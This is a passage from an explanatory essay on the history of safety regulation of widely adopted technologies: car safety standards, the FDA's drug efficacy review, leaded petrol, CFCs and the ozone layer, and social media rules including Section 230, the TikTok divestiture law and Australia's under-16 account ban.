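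Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. His baseline is a world in which cars never improved after 1960 and nobody wore a belt. Mashaw and Harfst find that baseline hard to believe. They point out that all eighteen life-saving technologies NHTSA linked to its passenger-car standards were on sale in some models before the agency required them. They add that, by NHTSA's own figures, nearly three quarters of the fall in the death rate of people in cars and light trucks up to 2002 did not depend on the equipment. But they also doubt that, without regulation, carmakers would have developed a market for safety or the air bag industry would have survived.

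The U.S. road death rate fell from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.10 in 2025, according to The Long and Short and the U.S. Department of Transportation. Between 2000 and 2013, road deaths fell by an average of 56 per cent in nineteen other rich countries and by 31 per cent in the United States, the smallest fall in the group. People in those countries also depend heavily on cars, so it is hard to blame the smaller American decline on widespread adoption.

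### Medicines already on the shelf

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a relative of antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but generally not that the drugs worked. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, quotes the agency's former chief counsel on the evidence companies usually sent. A company physician would give a local doctor some samples, and the doctor would write back that he had tried them on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

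Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in the late 1950s because he thought its prices were too high. Companies replied that research was expensive, which drew attention to how bad the research was. A former medical director of one large firm agreed that most research fails, but complained that the companies "market so many of their failures". Consumers liked the hearings, but Kefauver's bill lacked enough support in the Senate, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts.

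Companies sold thalidomide, a sedative, in more than 40 countries, and some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 health officials abroad linked it to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the manufacturer had too little evidence that it was safe. The manufacturer had still distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients as an experimental drug, often without their knowledge, and the FDA identified 17 affected babies. Kelsey recalled that after five or six years of fighting over new drug laws, the opposition "suddenly melted away". Congress unanimously passed a new one in October 1962.

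The law did not match the disaster very well. The FDA had used its existing powers to keep thalidomide off the market, and Congress mainly added a requirement to prove that drugs worked, which had little to do with birth defects. It also required researchers to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. Most of the provisions on prices, the original point of the bill, were dropped. Kefauver's hearings had already produced a bill and extensive evidence, and the thalidomide disaster won the votes to pass it. Americans learned of the harm from what had happened to children in other countries, whereas Parson's account would suggest that the evidence came from widespread use in America.

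Congress applied the new requirement to drugs already on sale. These included about 4,000 medicines that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of outside experts reviewed about 3,400 of them and 16,000 claims about what they could treat. The panels found 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

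Getting the rest off the market was harder. When the FDA tried to remove Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, a court stopped it. The agency might have had to hold a formal hearing for every drug, which would have taken far too long. So it wrote a regulation that gave a company a hearing only if it could produce at least two properly controlled studies in the drug's favour. The courts accepted this. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had not found good enough evidence in any of them to grant one.

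In this review, a company with no data lost its right to sell, whereas a lack of data protected existing chemicals under the 1976 act. By 1984 the FDA had finished 98 per cent of the review and had judged about a third of the drugs ineffective. The last 2 per cent has been slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions from as late as 2022, so some ineffective medicines stayed on the market for another sixty years. It also lists a few cases that are still open, and drugs in those cases may stay on sale.

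The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, and that patients had lost more from this than they had gained from the law. Others blamed part of the fall on a shortage of good ideas for drugs. The debate continued until the 1990s, when drug companies began paying fees to speed up reviews. It was much more about new medicines than about the old ones the FDA had removed.

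### Leaded petrol, 1923 to 2021

Leaded petrol drew health warnings early. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became violently delirious and died. Workers also died at General Motors and DuPont plants. Several cities and states banned the fuel, the manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. An oil company executive called the additive a gift of God, but Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison city streets, and that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

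A committee of experts then spent seven months examining about 250 drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and heavier use might cause harm that such a short study could not detect. It advised the government to keep investigating. The government left most of the research to Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. By the late 1930s, around 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

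Kehoe maintained that people had always carried some lead in their bodies and could tolerate it below a certain level. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had needed uncontaminated samples to measure the age of the Earth, argued that the typical American had roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead. His evidence seriously weakened Kehoe's case, but a change in the car industry was needed before the law changed.

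The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants, not including lead, from new cars by 90 per cent. The most practical way to comply was the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. General Motors, which in 1962 had sold its share of the company that made the lead additive, now wanted lead out of petrol, so the additive's makers faced opposition from the country's largest carmaker as well as from doctors. The new EPA required most large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974, in time for the first cars with converters. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their other petrol to protect health. The manufacturers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four, accepting that the EPA could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of actual harm.

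A national health survey then settled much of the science, because it happened to be taking blood samples between 1976 and 1980, just as drivers were switching to unleaded fuel. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent in those four years, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. The Reagan administration at first considered relaxing the limits, but tightened them instead. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year, after its economists calculated that the benefits would greatly exceed the cost. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

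Other countries took longer to give up leaded petrol. By the 1990s, most rich countries had phased it out or were doing so, but most developing countries were still selling it in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Innospec, the last big producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges over bribes to officials in Indonesia and Iraq, who had helped keep their countries buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

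Opponents of lead therefore lost more than the first round or two. One American oil company had sold lead-free petrol for decades, so a substitute was available for much of this time. Lead also fits Parson's description of a harder case, in which researchers discover that a known poison does damage at doses previously thought harmless. But Henderson had suspected this in 1925, and for forty years hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to test his suspicion.

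### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who found the lead additive, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, which made them safer than earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. By 1974 companies were making close to a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans.

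That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed that they were dangerous, but disputed that the existing evidence showed this.

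Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays after hearing that the chemicals might damage the ozone layer, manufacturers had cheap alternative propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Phasing out CFCs was harder in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, where their use kept growing. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

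In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The following year an American industry group that included DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. The group thought the United States might otherwise act alone and leave European competitors unrestricted, and DuPont probably also expected to profit from selling substitutes. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their CFC use by the end of the century. Negotiators agreed to this before scientists had shown that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. They deliberately kept the hole out of the talks, though they were very probably thinking about it.

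Halving CFC use would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the protocol required regular reviews of the science and the available technology, and let its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years and money to help them switch. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty made it costly to stay out, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

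Parson, who has also written a history of the ozone negotiations, uses the search for CFC substitutes as an example of how arguments about feasibility become easier to win. Some electronics firms that had thought they could not do without CFC solvents found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all. But the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, while they do not deplete ozone, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the protocol's members agreed to reduce those as well.

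The world has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. The protocol's scientific advisers expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The EPA has estimated that the protocol and its later amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This estimate assumes that there would have been no controls without the protocol, which is probably too pessimistic because some countries would have acted anyway.

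### Why the rules came when they did

Disasters seem most likely to bring about safety rules when somebody has already prepared a bill and opponents can't easily explain the deaths away. Thalidomide did what years of hearings had failed to do, and the Antarctic measurements made a theoretical danger look real. But the deaths in New Jersey in 1924 were as shocking as any in these histories, and leaded petrol was back on sale within two years. Its makers could blame the deaths on conditions inside the plants, which were indeed much more dangerous than the street. Congress weakened the rules on supplements despite the deaths linked to L-tryptophan. There was no new disaster behind the car safety rules of 1966. People were dying on the roads as before, but General Motors had behaved disgracefully.

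In every case, users had a workable substitute, in a broad sense of the term. Drivers kept their cars and still filled them with petrol. Families kept their refrigerators, and patients whose medicine had failed the FDA's review could often take another that worked. The saccharin ban, by contrast, threatened to take away something people wanted and offered nothing in its place. The availability of substitutes may be the main reason so few users defended the industry. It also suggests that having many users is a weaker barrier to regulation than it looks when a regulator can change the product and leave its main use alone.

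Splits within industry mattered a great deal in regulating lead and ozone, because in each case a powerful company decided that it would gain more from a rule than from fighting one. But carmakers were fairly united in 1966, as were drug companies until thalidomide, so regulation can't depend on a split. Splits may matter more for slow poisons, whose victims are hard to identify and therefore hard to organise. Unlike General Motors, children with slightly lower intelligence test scores from lead exposure had no lobby in 1970.

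Standing powers let regulators build on a first success. The EPA cut lead by 90 per cent in 1985 without a new act of Congress, and the members of the Montreal Protocol turned a weak treaty into a strong one within five years. The FDA could rewrite its procedures when Upjohn took it to court. Such powers are much less useful to an agency that expects to be overruled, as with NHTSA, which had broad powers too but was made wary of using them by judges and Congress.

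Another, less encouraging possibility is that these technologies came under control in the United States because their critics happened to seek regulation at a favorable time. Congress passed the drug law in 1962, the car safety law in 1966 and the Clean Air Act in 1970, all with almost no opposition in the final votes. Americans trusted their government much more in those years than they have since, and Congress was creating regulators at a rate it has not matched. The Montreal Protocol, which President Reagan supported despite his dislike of regulation, is evidence against this explanation, as are the lead rules of 1985. But both relied on laws or agencies created in the earlier period.

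### Waiting for old machines to wear out

Most car safety rules apply only to new models. As with factories, this is cheaper than altering what is already built, and it avoids a fight with the owners, but it means that the cars on the road change slowly. Kahane estimates that safety equipment saved 816 lives in 1968, when the first federal standards took effect, and 4,040 in 1978. The figure then stagnated as fewer people wore seat belts, before more than doubling between 1984 and 1988, when states began requiring drivers to wear them. Those laws applied to old cars as well as new ones, so their effect did not depend on people buying new cars.

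The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) finds that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most cars on the road. The institute expected side air bags and antilock brakes to take 31 years to reach 95 per cent, according to Automotive Fleet. The wait has been getting longer. Mashaw and Harfst note that the average American car or light truck was 8.4 years old in 1995 and 11.4 in 2014. They cite the institute's estimate that a federal mandate can bring widespread use forward by up to six years, and a separate insurance industry estimate of fifteen years for collision warnings.

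A rule on petrol can take effect quickly because drivers burn the fuel within weeks. When the EPA cut the lead in leaded petrol in 1985, lead emissions from old cars fell before their owners replaced them. The original 1974 rule had worked more slowly because it required unleaded fuel for new cars but let old ones keep using leaded. CFCs are an intermediate case because governments could stop production, but people kept their old refrigerators, and the gas in them and in foam insulation has kept leaking.

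A late rule therefore involves two delays, one before it passes and another before it covers most of the products in use. The second delay depends on how long the product lasts and whether its maker can change it after sale. Applying a rule to new units first can still be worthwhile when the alternative is no rule.

### What the delay cost

The best estimates of harm are for lead. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues used blood surveys and records of petrol use to estimate Americans' exposure to lead in early childhood. They estimated that more than 170 million people alive in 2015 had exceeded 5 micrograms per decilitre of blood as young children, a level that health officials then considered a sign of concern. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 for each person in the country and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. The method requires much extrapolation,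 particularly for the decades before anyone surveyed blood lead, but even half of that loss would be large. Researchers have also linked lead to heart disease and early death. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents over 1.2 million premature deaths a year worldwide, though this estimate is rougher because it applies findings from a few countries to all the others.

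Leaded fuel is therefore a counterexample to the idea that widespread adoption prevents regulation, and also one of the best arguments for acting early. The ban worked, and blood lead levels fell almost as soon as refiners removed the lead. But the damage to children who had already breathed it, such as those who grew up beside busy roads in 1970, was mostly permanent. Parson's condition that nature must be forgiving needs to cover people as well, because they may not recover even when a river or the atmosphere does.

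Kahane's figures allow a rough estimate of how many lives earlier improvements in car safety would have saved. Safety equipment saved about 22,500 people in the first ten years of federal standards, from 1968 to 1977, and about 1,800 in the eight years before. If the same improvements had arrived ten years sooner, perhaps 20,000 more people would have survived the decade before 1968, and more after that. This is conceivable because Ford was already selling some of the equipment in 1956, although engineers knew less then and there were fewer cars. No comparable estimate exists for the patients who took useless medicines while better ones were available.

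The world was lucky with ozone. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their model, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and two thirds by 2065. Governments acted about thirteen years after the first scientific warning, which was soon enough for CFCs but might not have been for a slightly different chemical. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds using bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

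## Social media: regulation after billions had joined

Congress wrote a rule for online platforms in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, and it favoured the platforms. Other governments have since imposed much stricter rules on an industry that had 5.24 billion active users by late 2025, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). The usual warning, that governments waited too long and then found the platforms too popular to restrain, is therefore not quite right on either point.

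### An early rule that favoured the platforms

In the 1990s, American judges had to decide whether online services were responsible for what their customers wrote. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the text. In 1995 a New York judge ruled against its competitor Prodigy, reasoning that it had acted as a publisher by removing offensive posts. Companies were therefore safest if they did not moderate at all. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, thought this was absurd. The House adopted their remedy by 420 votes to 4, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

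Under Section 230, an online service is not the publisher of what other people post on it. Someone defamed in a post can sue the person who wrote it, but generally not the service. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. It does not cover federal crimes or copyright.

Judges soon read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to take the posts down. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the law barred him from suing America Online, even though the company knew about the posts.

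About 40 million people used the internet in 1996, according to the Supreme Court, and online discussion mostly took place on message boards. Congress was not thinking about feeds in which an algorithm chooses what each of billions of people sees. Collingridge described a similar problem, although he worried about governments restricting a technology in ignorance, whereas Congress had protected one.

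The episode fits Coate and Morris's model better than most. Companies that had built their businesses on Section 230 had much more to lose from a change in it than they would have in 1996. Section 230 gave social media companies immunity before they became popular, so they did not gain it through their popularity.

### Why Congress has changed so little

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both called for the repeal of Section 230, but Congress has not repealed it. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left the section in place, and Congress overrode the veto.

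Section 230 has survived partly because its critics want opposite things. Many Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material, while many Republicans think they already remove too much. Technology companies lobby hard to keep the law, and so do operators of small forums and Wikipedia's parent organisation, which could not easily afford to defend lawsuits over what their users write. Repeal might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because the First Amendment protects much unpleasant speech and platforms could still win many of the lawsuits that Section 230 now stops early.

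Congress has substantially narrowed Section 230 once, in 2018, when it removed immunity for sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. The Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 2, after Facebook changed its position and supported it. The results discouraged further attempts. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements, and sex workers said they had lost a way to screen clients. The Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once by early 2021.

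The Supreme Court could have narrowed Section 230 in 2023, in a case about whether it covers YouTube's recommendations. Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet", and the Court decided the case without ruling on the law. Lower courts have been more willing to let lawsuits proceed despite Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, after three young men died in a car that had reached 123 miles per hour. The parents blamed the product's design, not anything a user had posted. Lawyers have since brought many more cases on this theory, including some against AI companies.

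Congress wrote other early rules for the same industry. A 1998 copyright law protects a platform only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. Film studios and record companies were well organised and got this condition, while platforms had nearly unconditional immunity from claims by less organised people in Zeran's position. YouTube grew enormous while obeying the stricter copyright rule, and built software to find infringing videos. Also in 1998, Congress required websites to get parents' permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. A general website has to do so only if it actually knows the child's age, so platforms ask for a date of birth and children lie about it. All of these laws are still in force and each has shaped what platforms do, so a stricter rule on defamation or harassment might have lasted just as long.

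A European Union directive of 2000 gave platforms immunity for illegal material only if they act promptly once they know about it. American platforms became about as popular in Europe as at home, so they did not need Section 230 to win European users, though it may have helped them get started. In 2022 the EU added the Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million users in the EU, so gaining users brings a platform more regulation. These services must assess the risks they create and give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, partly because X had obstructed researchers. The fine was €120 million, a small sum for X's owner, Elon Musk.

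Section 230 does not prevent Congress from passing laws on privacy, age limits or addictive design, so it explains only part of America's record on regulating social media. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children, but the House never voted on it. Some House Republicans feared it would lead to censorship, and the largest platforms had lobbied against it.

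### The law against TikTok

In March 2024, when the short-video app TikTok said it had 170 million American users, the House considered a bill to bar app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The sponsors feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they watched. The bill was more a national security measure than a safety rule, and it threatened a foreign company whose American competitors stood to gain, so it was easier to pass than a rule for all platforms would have been. It still tested whether a very large number of users could stop Congress.

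On 7 March, the day a House committee was due to vote on the bill, TikTok mobilised its users, as Uber had done against city governments. It warned them of a shutdown, asked for their postcodes and offered to connect them to their representatives. So many people called that some offices switched off their phones, and many of the callers were clearly children. The committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0. The bill's supporters said the calls showed how a foreign-owned app could stir up the American public. Six days later the House passed it, 352 to 65.

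In April congressional leaders attached a revised version of the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package by 79 votes to 18, and Biden signed it. The revision gave ByteDance about nine months to sell instead of six. Supporters said a sale would take time, but the change also moved the deadline to 19 January 2025, after the November election, so members would not face voters just after a ban took effect.

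TikTok and some of its users sued. On 17 January the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech but found the government's concern about data sufficient to justify it. They treated TikTok's scale as part of the justification, because more users meant that China could learn about more Americans. In the Court's gun cases, by contrast, widespread ownership helps to protect a weapon.

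TikTok shut down on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. On his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He later extended the delay four times, although the law allowed only one extension, of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February because fines of $5,000 per user could in theory have reached $850 billion. They readmitted it after the attorney general assured them in writing that they were safe from the fines.

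In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance handed the American app to a new joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Critics doubted that the licence was legal, because the law forbids the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm.

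The users' calls fairly clearly did not save TikTok in Congress, and they may have hurt its case. Users probably mattered more later. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but came out against a ban in March 2024, and he later said he had a warm spot for TikTok because he thought it had helped him with young voters. Support for a ban among American adults fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. By January 2025 even some Democrats who had voted for the law, including their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted to give TikTok more time. Users were now days away from losing the app, and politicians seem to have found that harder to face than they had the previous spring.

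The investors' role is harder to judge. Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor, co-founded a trading firm that owned about 15 per cent of ByteDance. Trump met him shortly before changing his mind, but said they had not discussed TikTok. Investors had a more visible effect on the final terms. Some of ByteDance's existing backers got shares in the venture, and Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, was an ally of the president. Vice President JD Vance valued the American business at about $14 billion, much less than most earlier estimates, so the buyers probably paid less than it was worth.

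But the delay depended on the president's orders. Congress had passed the law and the Supreme Court had upheld it, so without those orders Apple and Google would have had to keep TikTok out of their stores, whatever its users wanted. The law's supporters had succeeded despite TikTok's 170 million users, but the president's decision not to enforce it delayed it by a year and probably weakened it.

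### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

TikTok's 170 million users may not all oppose a ban. Some people use a product because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that an offer would later be drawn at random, and that a student would get it only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. Someone who exaggerated might miss a good offer, and someone who asked for too little might have to give up the app for less than it was worth to them.

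Next, students named their price for leaving if the researchers also offered to pay every other participant at their university to leave, in which case some of their friends would presumably leave too. Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participants at the university, including the student's own. Students could ask for money to accept this or offer money to make it happen. The researchers told students that they would deactivate the accounts if two-thirds of those at their university signed up, according to a draft of the paper (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45 per cent.

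The average answers of current users were:

| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves, and others get offers to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants on campus leave | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

On these averages, a TikTok user is $55 better off on the app than as the only person off it, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Most of the app's apparent value comes from not being left out. Students without an account disliked the apps even more, and 83 per cent of those not on TikTok would pay something to have it switched off. To check that students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology, the researchers ran the same test on map apps and found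 no trap. Only 5 per cent said they would rather live in a world without map apps.

When a company that opposes a rule puts a notice in its app, it is roughly asking users whether they want to lose their account, and most will say no. Some of them would say yes to a rule that removed everyone at once. The company can therefore count as supporters many people who might welcome the rule. Saccharin was different, because a person who drank diet cola gained nothing when other people gave it up.

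Ordinary estimates of what a platform is worth to its users measure only the first kind of answer. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, chosen to represent the country's internet users. On average, users wanted $101 to give up Facebook for a month and $78 to give up X, with the other two platforms in between. These sums are even larger than the students' and come from a much better sample. But Aral and colleagues asked people about leaving on their own, so the results don't show whether older users are trapped.

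The students' answers should also be read with some caution. Bursztyn and colleagues note that older people may worry less about missing out and use the platforms more for information. The averages also hide disagreement among the students, since 60 per cent of TikTok users but only 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. On a simpler survey question the pattern reversed, with only 33 per cent of TikTok users saying they would prefer a world without TikTok and 57 per cent of Instagram users saying they would prefer one without Instagram. Perhaps a month off the app alongside friends is more attractive than losing it permanently. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea, having founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

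Wishing that an app would disappear doesn't turn into political support for a law. People who love TikTok will call Congress about it, but people who feel trapped by it probably won't. As the January 2025 deadline approached, hundreds of thousands of Americans signed up for Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, within a few days. The experiment gives legislators a reason to distrust a company's user count as a measure of opposition, but they can't use it to predict how many angry calls they will get. Bursztyn and colleagues don't recommend a ban for adults. They prefer rules against features that make it unpleasant to stay away from an app, such as hiding comments from people without an account.

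### Australia's minimum age of 16

In November 2024 Australia's parliament voted to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The lower house passed the bill by 102 votes to 13. The ban also covered existing accounts, so platforms had to find and close those held by under-16s by 10 December 2025. Companies that break the law can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties.

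The users who stood to lose their accounts were too young to vote, while their parents were voters and mostly supported the idea. This helps explain why a government could remove millions of accounts when Congress found it so hard to remove one app. The law is therefore weak evidence about rules that would restrict adults.

Platforms removed about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety. The platforms had blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later said the law had affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media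 ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

These totals make the law look more effective than it has been. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or abandoned. eSafety's ongoing study of more than 4,000 children and families found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent before the law to 42.1 per cent three months after it. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents over the same period and also found little change. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, and only about two-thirds had encountered any age check, EducationHQ reports.

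Some of this use is legal, because a child may still watch videos without an account. Industry data was more favourable, with about a fifth of under-16s still on social media after two months, according to Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, Snapchat after social media ban* (2026). But that figure is hard to reconcile with the surveys, and most of the evidence is less favourable.

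Children needed little skill to evade the law. Most who had accounts before it took effect had kept them or opened new ones, mainly, they said, because the platforms' checks did not work. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that only 7 per cent told eSafety they had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Others got past the age checks by drawing moustaches on their faces.

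The collective trap suggests another reason for the poor results, and several of the same researchers investigated it. Their survey of 835 Australian teenagers, four months after the law took effect, found that about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds were complying, according to co-author Cass Sunstein in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that teenagers said they would want two out of three of their peers to comply before they did so themselves, and that they thought those who complied were less popular. Compliance was far below that level, so early leavers would be expected to return, and two months later it had fallen to about 5 per cent. In the follow-up survey, half the teenagers said they had left at least one platform at first but returned when they saw that most others had stayed,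 according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*.

A law that removes a quarter of the users may therefore leave them worse off, since they lose the app while their friends stay on it. In eSafety's study, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, a small sign of the benefit that a fuller exit might bring. However, parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds knew less than before about what their children did online.

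It is too early to know whether the law has improved anyone's mental health. The regulator, eSafety, defends the law by saying that its effect will be measured "over generations", a timescale that would make this defence very hard to disprove. The long timescale makes some sense, though, because a child who has never had an account may find it easier to go without one than a 15-year-old who has just lost theirs. eSafety planned to collect its twelve-month data in November and December 2026 and to survey the families again a year later, according to its *Early days, early insights* (2026).

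Enforcement has been slow so far. In March 2026, Australia's regulator, eSafety, announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide by mid-year whether to act (eSafety, 2026). To win in court, the regulator must show that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps", which depends on what the available checks cost and how well they work. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the regulator had new powers and was preparing a case over all five services but had not filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The companies say they are complying, and Meta wants Apple and Google to check ages in their operating systems or app stores instead. The law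 also faces challenges in Australia's highest court, which heard them in November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

### Who has followed

More than 60 countries were formally considering age restrictions by October 2026, but Perrino counted only seven that had put bans into effect. Perrino also lists 11 countries that have passed or implemented some national age restriction: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Their rules differ considerably in the ages and services they cover, and some of these governments may be as interested in political control as in children's safety. Britain's plan for under-16s, announced in June, would cover services including Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social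 media use* (2026).

Companies have slowed at least one of these laws. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after platforms declined to carry out the required identity checks. They said that handling so many identity documents would put users' data at risk, a fair objection that also serves their interests. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected full bans for other reasons. Canada has proposed rules on safe design instead of a full ban. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s, which would override member states' separate plans.

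The United States is not on Perrino's list. A Senate bill would keep children under 13 off social media and stop platforms from using under-17s' data to recommend content to them. It was still pending in June 2026, although nine states had passed their own laws for minors by the end of 2025. American teenagers use much the same apps as Australian teenagers and started using them at about the same time, so widespread adoption cannot explain why Congress still relies on an age rule from 1998.

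## Whether faster adoption leaves less time to regulate

A technology can be widespread without having spread quickly. Americans owned more than 75 million cars when Congress passed the safety law of 1966, but ownership had taken about sixty years to reach that level. Uber's cheap service spread across the country in about two years. Governments eventually regulated cars, leaded petrol and CFCs, but they had decades to discover the harm these caused. Those histories are weaker evidence about whether governments can regulate a technology that reaches as many people in three or four years.

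### Callander's race

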